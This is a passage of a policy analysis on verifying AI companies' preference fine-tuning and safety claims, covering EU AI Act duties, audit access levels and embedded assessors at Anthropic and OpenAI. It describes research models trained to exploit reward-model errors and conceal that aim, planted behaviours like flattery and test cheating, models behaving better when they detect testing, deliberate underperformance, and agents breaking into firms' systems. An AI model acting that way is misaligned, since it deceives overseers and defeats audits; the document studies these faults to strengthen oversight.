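Retesting after fine-tuning is harder to organise because so many people fine-tune models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models derived from four small open ones. A regulator couldn't examine them all, and a full evaluation would be excessive for a student's experiment. The duty to retest makes more sense for a company that offers a fine-tuned model to the public or uses one where mistakes are dangerous. That company also knows which languages and tasks the model will handle. The original developer could help by publishing a standard test and its own model's results, so that customers can compare their own results.

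A small first check would probably catch a large loss of safety. If fine-tuning had raised the failure rate to 15%, as it did for the database task, 20 harmful requests would produce at least one failure 96% of the time. Finding a smaller rise, such as from 0.1% to 0.5%, would take hundreds or thousands of requests. The company should run either test on the finished model. Under the assumptions of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so a check halfway through would show only a sixteenth of the final loss.

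A company could report separate results for the model and the product with little extra work, because it can run the same prompts with the safeguards on and off. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used 1,100 risky medical questions and found that safety training, medical fine-tuning and external classifiers each fail in different ways. A single combined score would hide which one was at fault. The product's score matters most to users when only the company runs the product. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the regulator should base its decision on the model's score alone.

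Measuring depth would be a job for auditors, since it requires access to the token probabilities of both the pre-trained and the finished model. KL divergence by position is the obvious candidate, but, as noted earlier, it measures how much a model has changed and not in which direction. Bach and colleagues found that many of the tokens whose probabilities training had changed were punctuation and formatting, so a company could raise its score late in an answer by changing the model's style. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a better measure, which is how strongly training suppresses the words of unsafe answers. A new training method raised the average of this measure over tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

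Neither measure can yet be used as a pass-fail test, because nobody has established what value a model should need to pass, and because the position of a word means something different in a model that reasons before answering. The *ShallowDefend* model assesses a request before it replies, and its divergence peaks near the decision and then fades, as intended. An auditor could still use a depth measure to decide where to test harder or to compare two versions of the same model.

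### Training for the test

Any fixed test gives companies a reason to train for it. Shallow refusals are arguably already an example, because models learned to begin their responses in ways that satisfy ordinary safety tests. Keeping the questions secret would help only a little here, since a model can learn to handle a whole kind of question without becoming safer elsewhere.

The 2024 remedy gives a rough idea of how much such training carries over. It targeted answers that had started badly, and it removed more than 90% of the failures on tests of that kind. On a different kind of stress test, which the training had not covered, the failure rate on the same 330 requests fell by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The company's model was safer, but anyone who looked only at the first kind of test would have overestimated the improvement.

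A regulator could use that difference by announcing most of the conditions it will test and keeping at least one kind secret, changing it each year. If a model does well on the announced conditions and badly on the secret one, the company has probably trained for the test. This would be less effective against models that recognise when someone is testing them, and the regulator would need skilled staff to keep inventing new tests. The announced tests would still be useful, because a company that trains its model to refuse in nine languages to pass them has fixed a real fault, even if the tenth language remains a problem.

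## European Union: documentation and testing duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of large models to document how they trained the models, and lets a regulator demand the documents and test the models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The regulator can learn far more than the public, but none of the EU's rules for these models directly requires a company to say how it chose its evaluators or how often they agreed with each other.

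### Two tiers of models

The duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

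Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models (including by adversarial testing), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole that can spread at scale. Unlike SB 53's definition, it isn't limited to large single incidents, so it could cover a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad advice. However, the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The definition doesn't settle whether flattery meets this condition, and a company could argue that flattery requires no special capability.

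Most firms that fine-tune someone else's model don't take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if they change the model significantly, and its rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, a firm would have to train it on more than about 3.3 trillion to meet that test. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses about a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, although fine-tuning on that scale can seriously weaken a model's refusals.

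The Commission also counts every version a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so a version released today may still benefit from the delay if it comes from an older run. The Commission concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details. Outsiders may therefore not know which duties already apply to the assistant they are using.

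### Who sees what

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The summary of training content and, in some cases, a summary of the company's safety report | On release |
| Firms building on the model | Intended uses, input and output types, broad data sources and how the company cleaned the data | Without having to ask, with further details normally within 14 days of a request |
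| The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | The full technical documentation | On request |
| The AI Office, for models with systemic risk | The company's safety framework and a report on each model | Without having to ask |
| National authorities | Most of the technical documentation, with less precise figures | Through the AI Office |

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary, because releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data.

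### What Annex XI requires

*Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the technical documentation must contain. Its first section, which applies to every provider, requires a description of the "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe the type, origin and amount of data, how they selected the data, and their methods for detecting biases.

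These are good questions for a company that uses preference fine-tuning. A full answer would describe the reward the model optimises for and mention the assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry formula, that everyone can be put on one shared scale. But the annex requires this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and it qualifies the point on design choices with "as applicable". A company could reply that it optimises for helpful, honest and safe answers, and then argue with the AI Office about whether that was enough.

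The second section applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. Where "applicable", they must also describe in detail their measures for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This is the annex's only mention of alignment.

The phrase "where applicable" should not exempt chatbot developers, since almost every chatbot goes through such fine-tuning. The word "measures" is a bigger problem because it could cover everything the company did to align the model, including its instructions to evaluators, or only an outline of the procedure.

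A company whose model falls below the systemic-risk tier must still describe preference fine-tuning, because the first section covers training methods, but it can do so much more briefly.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, independent experts published a voluntary Code of Practice that turns these duties into specific steps. Following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive proof. By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

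*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) contains a Model Documentation Form, which companies may fill in to meet the duties in Annex XI's first section. The chapter suggests a length for most answers.

| Field | Suggested length |
|---|---|
| Main stages of training, methods, assumptions and what the model optimises for | 400 words |
| How and why the company made its key design choices | 200 words |
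| How it obtained and selected data, including how it annotated them | 300 words |
| How it dealt with identifiable biases in the data | 200 words |

The AI Office and national authorities can request all four answers, but the Form does not provide for sharing any of them with firms that build on the model. Those firms see whether the company ticked the box for "user data", and they can request any other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A firm making a medical assistant could reasonably ask how often the model gave harmful answers in each language, and the company might provide the figures.

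A sample answer on training in the Form describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (an epoch is one pass through the data) to align it with human values and make it more useful. A company that followed this example would disclose that it used human preferences and how many times it went through them, but not whose preferences they were, whether it used a reward model or how far it let the policy move from its starting point.

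The Form's field on annotation, which covers "methods and resources", comes closest to describing the evaluators. But the same 300 words also have to cover web scraping, licensed data and synthetic data. A plausible entry would be "Paid contractors compared pairs of answers on our labelling platform".

The figure for the amount of data is even less informative about preferences. Suppose a company trains on 15 trillion tokens, including a million preference pairs with two 500-token answers each, or a billion tokens in all the pairs. The Form requires the total to two significant figures, which here means to the nearest trillion, so the company could collect a hundred times as many pairs and still report the same number.

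These weaknesses matter less if the AI Office follows up, since it can ask for any additional information it needs for its work. Companies must also update the documentation when they release a new version and keep old versions for ten years. If a company added users' ratings to its reward, the AI Office could compare the documentation from before and after the change. But it sees the documentation only on request, and each request must state a purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, so it would need some reason to ask.

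### Safety reports and outside evaluators

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises its steps. A company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks of a particular model, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that covers this work, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations.

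The tests must cover how the model tends to behave as well as what it can do. A company could include tests for sycophancy or for following the grader, if it regards these as sources of systemic risk. The Code sets no pass rate comparable to China's 90%, so companies write and justify their own criteria. These criteria can keep up with new models, but a company can also choose a standard it already meets. The AI Office can object, although it would need the expertise to show that a criterion was too weak.

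The safeguards listed in the Code include refusal training, filters, monitoring and staged access. Trained refusals can depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, so an AI Office official should look for failure rates under changed conditions. The official has grounds to ask for these rates because, under the Code, companies must leave a safety margin for ways around their safeguards and for tests that don't reveal everything the model can do.

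According to the overview, companies must also give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

Testing the ordinary version and the one with few safeguards on the same prompts would show how much the safeguards contribute, but not how the company trained either version. The company can provide access through an API, which lets evaluators send prompts and receive answers. It does not have to provide this access if equally safe models are already available to evaluators.

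### The public summary

The summary of training content is the only document that every provider must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Data from preference fine-tuning could fall under any of five headings.

| Source of the preferences | Section of the template | What the company must say |
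|---|---|---|
| Published datasets | 2.1 | A general description, with names only for large datasets |
| Datasets obtained privately from other firms | 2.2 | Usually a general description, with names only if they are publicly known |
| The company's users | 2.4 | Whether it used their data, which products collected them and the type of data, such as text |
| AI feedback | 2.5 | Whether it used such data, their type and which model produced them |
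| People the company hired | 2.6 | Whether it used such data, and a narrative description |

The template mentions human-labelled datasets and human data for reinforcement learning only as examples under "other sources of data". It sets no minimum for the description, so one sentence might be enough. A company that uses another firm's model as a grader has to name that model, but it doesn't have to disclose where its human evaluators live, what they know or what instructions they received.

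Published preference datasets will almost never be large enough for a company to have to name them. The threshold is 3% of the combined size of all public datasets the company used for the same type of content. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens, and the million preference pairs in the earlier example contain one billion tokens.

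In the section on users, companies state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with the model, such as inputs and prompts. Ratings presumably count too. But a company that already answers "yes" could start rewarding the model for high ratings without changing its answer, as it could under California's AB 2013. Companies that train on more data must update the summary every six months if the data affect its content, or sooner if the change is significant. They never have to disclose the mix of sources.

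The summary must give more detail about web data, because its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. A large company must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content, as well as its crawlers and the dates of collection. The Commission says it also sought to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which includes most of what a reader would need to judge preference fine-tuning.

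Even these modest requirements have met resistance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many companies had published only brief summaries or none.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and require changes under Article 93. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

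Under *Article 92* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model on only two grounds, and must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It may check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, but only for models in the higher tier. A smaller chatbot that flatters its users could therefore be evaluated only if the AI Office suspected a breach of some duty and the company's documents didn't settle the matter.

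Once those conditions are met, access under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to all the access the company's own employees have. With the weights of the pre-trained and finished versions, the Commission's experts could measure how deep a model's refusals go.

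The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would largely stop companies from training for a known test, because they wouldn't see the questions. If the experts run the model on the company's servers, they still have to trust that the logging is off, so they would do better to test the weights on their own machines.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the company, and whether they have had a contract with it or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't say that one such contract disqualifies an expert, but a strict reading could exclude many of the most skilled evaluators, since AI companies are among their main clients.

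All this concerns access to the model, but evaluators' instructions, their individual judgments and the results of their screening tests are records of how the company made it. The AI Office would have a stronger legal basis for requesting them under Article 91, and it would have to explain why it needed them. For a model with systemic risk, it could say it was checking the description of "alignment and fine-tuning" in the technical documentation. For other models, it would have to rely on the vaguer duty to describe training methods and data.

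In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and a first examination of the evidence suggests that the company has broken the Act. In ordinary proceedings, the company gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

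### Amendments and first actions

This year's amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices. A fine-tuned medical model can fall outside the duties on general-purpose models because its developer used too little compute, while the high-risk rules for the device that contains it are still almost two years away.

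The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They could cover a companion app that learned to make lonely users dependent on it, whatever the size of the model. A regulator would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including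 some that had not published their training summaries. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it doesn't answer that one either.

Later requests dealt with AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken into other firms' systems. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission demanded information from both companies in October (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026) and asked for more in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the later questions, which covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are harder to monitor.

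The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. No reported request has concerned evaluators, rewards or sycophancy. These priorities are reasonable after a series of break-ins, but they leave the duties on preference fine-tuning untested.

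Uuk also summarises an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify these declarations. The AI Office could start inexpensively by repeating a small random sample of the tests in each Model Report.

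The AI Office has opened a complaint form for the public and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An evaluator employed by a labelling contractor could use the channel to report instructions that reward dangerous answers. But the evaluator couldn't tell whether the provider's documentation misdescribed those instructions, because that documentation is confidential.

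### The EU rules against the 2023 list

The table compares the EU rules, including the Code, with the eleven items that Casper and colleagues proposed. "Covered" means the rules require the information fairly directly. "Partly covered" means a company would disclose some of it when answering a broader question. "Absent" means a company could plausibly answer every specific question without mentioning it.

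| Item in the 2023 list | EU rules | Which models | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and its data | Covered | All | Annex XI requires both |
| Selection and training of evaluators | Absent | None | The Form covers annotation methods, but not hiring criteria or tests |
| Choice of examples to judge | Partly covered | All | There is only a general question about selecting data |
| Type of feedback | Partly covered | All | The summary separates people, users and AI, but not comparisons and ratings |
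| Quality and consistency of judgments | Absent | None | No question concerns agreement between evaluators |
| Loss function and treatment of disagreement | Partly covered | All | Training methods and assumptions are included, but disagreement is not |
| Tests of the reward model | Absent | None | The testing duties concern the general-purpose model itself |
| Tests of the policy | Covered | Systemic risk | Companies must document their evaluations and results |
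| Audits and red teaming | Covered | Systemic risk | Companies must describe internal and external adversarial testing |
| Expected risks and failures | Partly covered | Systemic risk | Companies must assess systemic risks, but not everyday faults |
| Monitoring and correction | Covered | Systemic risk | The Code requires monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents |

The EU regime is much stronger on the finished model than on the judgments that shaped it. This fits Guha and colleagues' preference for disclosures about performance. But if the AI Office finds that a model is sycophantic and wants to know why, it will have to request the missing facts one by one.

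For models with systemic risk, the AI Office could fill the three gaps without a new law by interpreting a "detailed description" of alignment and fine-tuning to include the missing information. For other models, the simplest opportunity is the next revision of the Code, and the Commission intends to consider revising it at least every two years. Adding three fields to the Form would be enough. They would cover how the company chose its evaluators, how often the evaluators agreed with one another and with their own earlier judgments, and how well the reward model predicted judgments kept out of its training. The AI Office would keep the answers confidential to protect trade secrets.

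## What outsiders can verify at each level of access

Most people who want to check a company's claims about preference fine-tuning have only its publications and its public chatbot. Some auditors get the model's weights, and this autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside organisations place staff inside the two companies. The European Commission can demand a company's documents and a model's weights. Each kind of access lets outsiders check different claims, so an auditor with a model's weights, for example, can't learn from them what the company paid its evaluators.

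### Behaviour that anyone can test

Outsiders can measure what a model does from its outputs alone. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy in 11 models without seeing any company's records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and makes tests easy to repeat.

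Repeating a test helps outsiders catch unannounced updates. Suppose a university sends an assistant 1,000 new prompts each week in which the user is in the wrong, and the assistant sides with the user in half of them. By chance alone, the result would typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points from one week to the next (√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1000)). A rise from 50% to 57% is more than three times that, so the university could say with some confidence that the assistant had changed.

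It could not identify the cause, because outputs don't show what the company rewarded, how it selected and instructed its evaluators or, as Shen and colleagues note, what it paid them.

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among three limits of testing only the finished model.

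### Planting a trace in the training data

An outsider can test some claims about training by planting something in the data beforehand. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, looked for a way to check whether a company trains models on customers' uploaded documents using reinforcement learning. Major providers say they do not do this by default, particularly for business customers.

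The auditor poses as an ordinary user and uploads documents containing a rare marker. In questions about these documents, the auditor asks the model for an odd stylistic pattern, such as a particular run of emojis, and gives better ratings to answers that include it. If the company trains on the ratings together with the documents, its reward model learns to favour the pattern when the marker is present, and the policy partly learns the same preference. If the company leaves the documents out, the marker is absent from the reward model's training data.

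Later the auditor shows the finished model new documents, with and without the marker, and calculates

score = average of [ log p(pattern, with marker) − log p(pattern, without marker) ]

A score near zero suggests the documents had no influence. Models trained on them typically scored about 0.08 on one of the two tasks, which means the marker made the pattern about 8% more likely (e^0.08 = 1.08). Only 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias reached the policy. An older method, which checks whether a model has memorised planted text, did little better than chance.

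For each task, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models, half of them with the documents. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of the models trained without the documents. On question answering, the test then correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with the documents, and on meeting summaries it flagged 60%. The 67% figure is quite uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

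A positive result would not be enough to accuse a company, though it could be grounds for an inspection. In the experiment, 87% of the models flagged on question answering had trained on the documents, but that share was high partly because half of all the models had. If only one company in ten broke its promise, the test would correctly flag 6.7% of all companies and wrongly flag another 9%, so most flagged companies would be innocent.

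The method also rests on assumptions that may not hold outside the laboratory. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data after any cleaning, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. One percent is about 310 conversations in a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, but 10,000 pairs in a dataset of a million preference pairs. The auditor also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which some companies don't provide. The researchers set their threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the planted examples. A real auditor has no such collection, although markers that nobody uploaded could serve as a partial substitute.

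Chen and colleagues suggest that the same approach could detect other kinds of feedback. A state could use it to test a company's claim not to train on users' thumbs-up ratings, since AB 2013's broad summaries leave this unclear. But planting biased ratings is a mild form of data poisoning, so the auditor would need legal permission. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices.

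### Looking for a planted fault

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to a practice audit of preference training. The researchers deliberately built a flaw into a model and asked teams who did not know about it to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors but held a few back. The model exploited those too, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal that aim.

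Four teams investigated. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking strange behaviour in conversation, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often recognise as concepts.

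This result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but it is limited evidence against black-box testing. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without deep access. The successful teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell which they needed. The data also included documents describing the reward model's supposed errors. A real company's preference data would contain only prompts, answers and choices, and an auditor would have to infer the errors from those.

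The same study introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and that message can reveal information the model has learned to hide when writing as the assistant. The fourth team might have done better with this technique.

A test with one model and four teams is too small to show which tools work best. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong or cheating on programming tests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to discourage the models from admitting it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A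 run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format, in bulk | 58.0% |
| The model's versions of the user's next message, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent's tool had chosen, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
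| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

These methods count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't let users write the start of its answer or remove the chat format. A law that gave auditors "black-box access" without mentioning these controls might leave them with the 35.5% method. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

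The results for individual behaviours are more useful than the averages for planning a sycophancy audit. The agent reliably found constant flattery through ordinary chat. It identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 with Petri's summaries, which draw on longer conversations. It rarely noticed when models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the helper model sampled many user messages, the agent caught this behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two such models, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

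Every model in the benchmark had a hidden fault, so these rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a normal model. With ten guesses per run, false reports could be common. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that faults planted by brief training may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually. Even the 22.2% average success rate on their hardest group could therefore overestimate how often the agent would succeed on a real model.

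### Why black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures. Testers also can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. They need to know which happened to judge whether the model's safety behaviour is shallow.

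*AuditBench* does not refute this. Its agent only had to name a behaviour, whereas an auditor may also need to find rare failures and explain their cause. The paper also cites another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see how quickly it stops refusing, and compare the pre-trained and finished versions to see how far into an answer safety training affects the output.

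An auditor with the weights can also work out what preference training favoured, because the DPO formula converts changes in a model's probabilities into differences in score. Suppose the model gave a flattering answer 20% of the time and an honest one 80% of the time before preference training, and now gives each half the time. The odds of the flattering answer have risen fourfold. If β was 0.1, training acted as if that answer scored 0.14 points higher than the honest one (0.1 × log 4). The auditor could repeat this for thousands of pairs to find out which qualities training rewarded, even if the company never wrote them down.

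This calculation assumes that training came close to the best policy for its reward and that nothing else changed the model between the two versions. It also requires the version from just before preference training. A legal right to "the model's weights" might not cover that version or the separate reward model used in RLHF, so a law should name both. It should also cover the intermediate versions needed to test whether a model follows its grader more closely as training continues.

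Companies may reasonably worry that an auditor will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor can run any analysis on the company's system but can't copy the weights. The company has to build the infrastructure for this, and the auditor has to trust that the model being analyzed is the right one.

None of this reveals who supplied the judgments. Outsiders, including auditors, need process access to see the evaluators' instructions, screening tests and individual choices, or to find out whether managers overruled a tester.

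METR's work at Anthropic shows what this kind of access can add, although it concerned the speed of AI research and not preference training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but only someone who could read both versions could see what it left out. An auditor could likewise compare a company's published account of its evaluators with its internal reports about them.

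### Assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require METR to redact certain sensitive ones.

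METR published its assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research on 5 November, after more than eleven weeks of work that included about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. If they trust METR, this is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

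OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much such an agreement can leave to the company:

| Subject | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
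| Access | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many training and test transcripts, and safety documents |
| Further access | Transluce may ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve them |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Publication | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce may examine at least one but may not publish results about it |
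| Disputes | Transluce can take them to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which also receives the unredacted report |

Transluce plans to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a misspecified reward to earn a high score without doing what its developer wanted. If OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees, Transluce can't be sure they are typical. Its best protection is the right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so that readers can see where the report is weakest.

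Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to undermine their own alignment or controls. Apollo may also publicly explain what limited its work. Both projects look at what training does to a model, but neither sets out to examine how OpenAI hires and instructs human evaluators.

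NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get employee-level access, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners.

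*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for sycophancy, since users gain nothing from waiting while the model continues to flatter them. A fixed deadline would limit the delay in both cases.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. A six-week visit in December, for example, would miss a reward signal that the company added the following March.

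### Independence, cost and confidentiality

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

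The objection about authority is the most serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, a power that a bank doesn't have over its supervisor. An evaluator who knows this may soften a criticism to keep the access, perhaps without noticing. The European Commission's right to inspect a model does not depend on the company's goodwill, so the Commission's findings could carry more weight even if its experts saw less at first.

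Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, and urge research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself.

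Auditing with deep access also takes a lot of skilled labour. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, mainly on one question. A full audit of evaluators, rewards and safety behaviour would take much more, and few people have the skills. Regulators should probably start with less demanding work, such as inspecting hiring files and testing released models for sycophancy, and save the experts for companies whose results look wrong.

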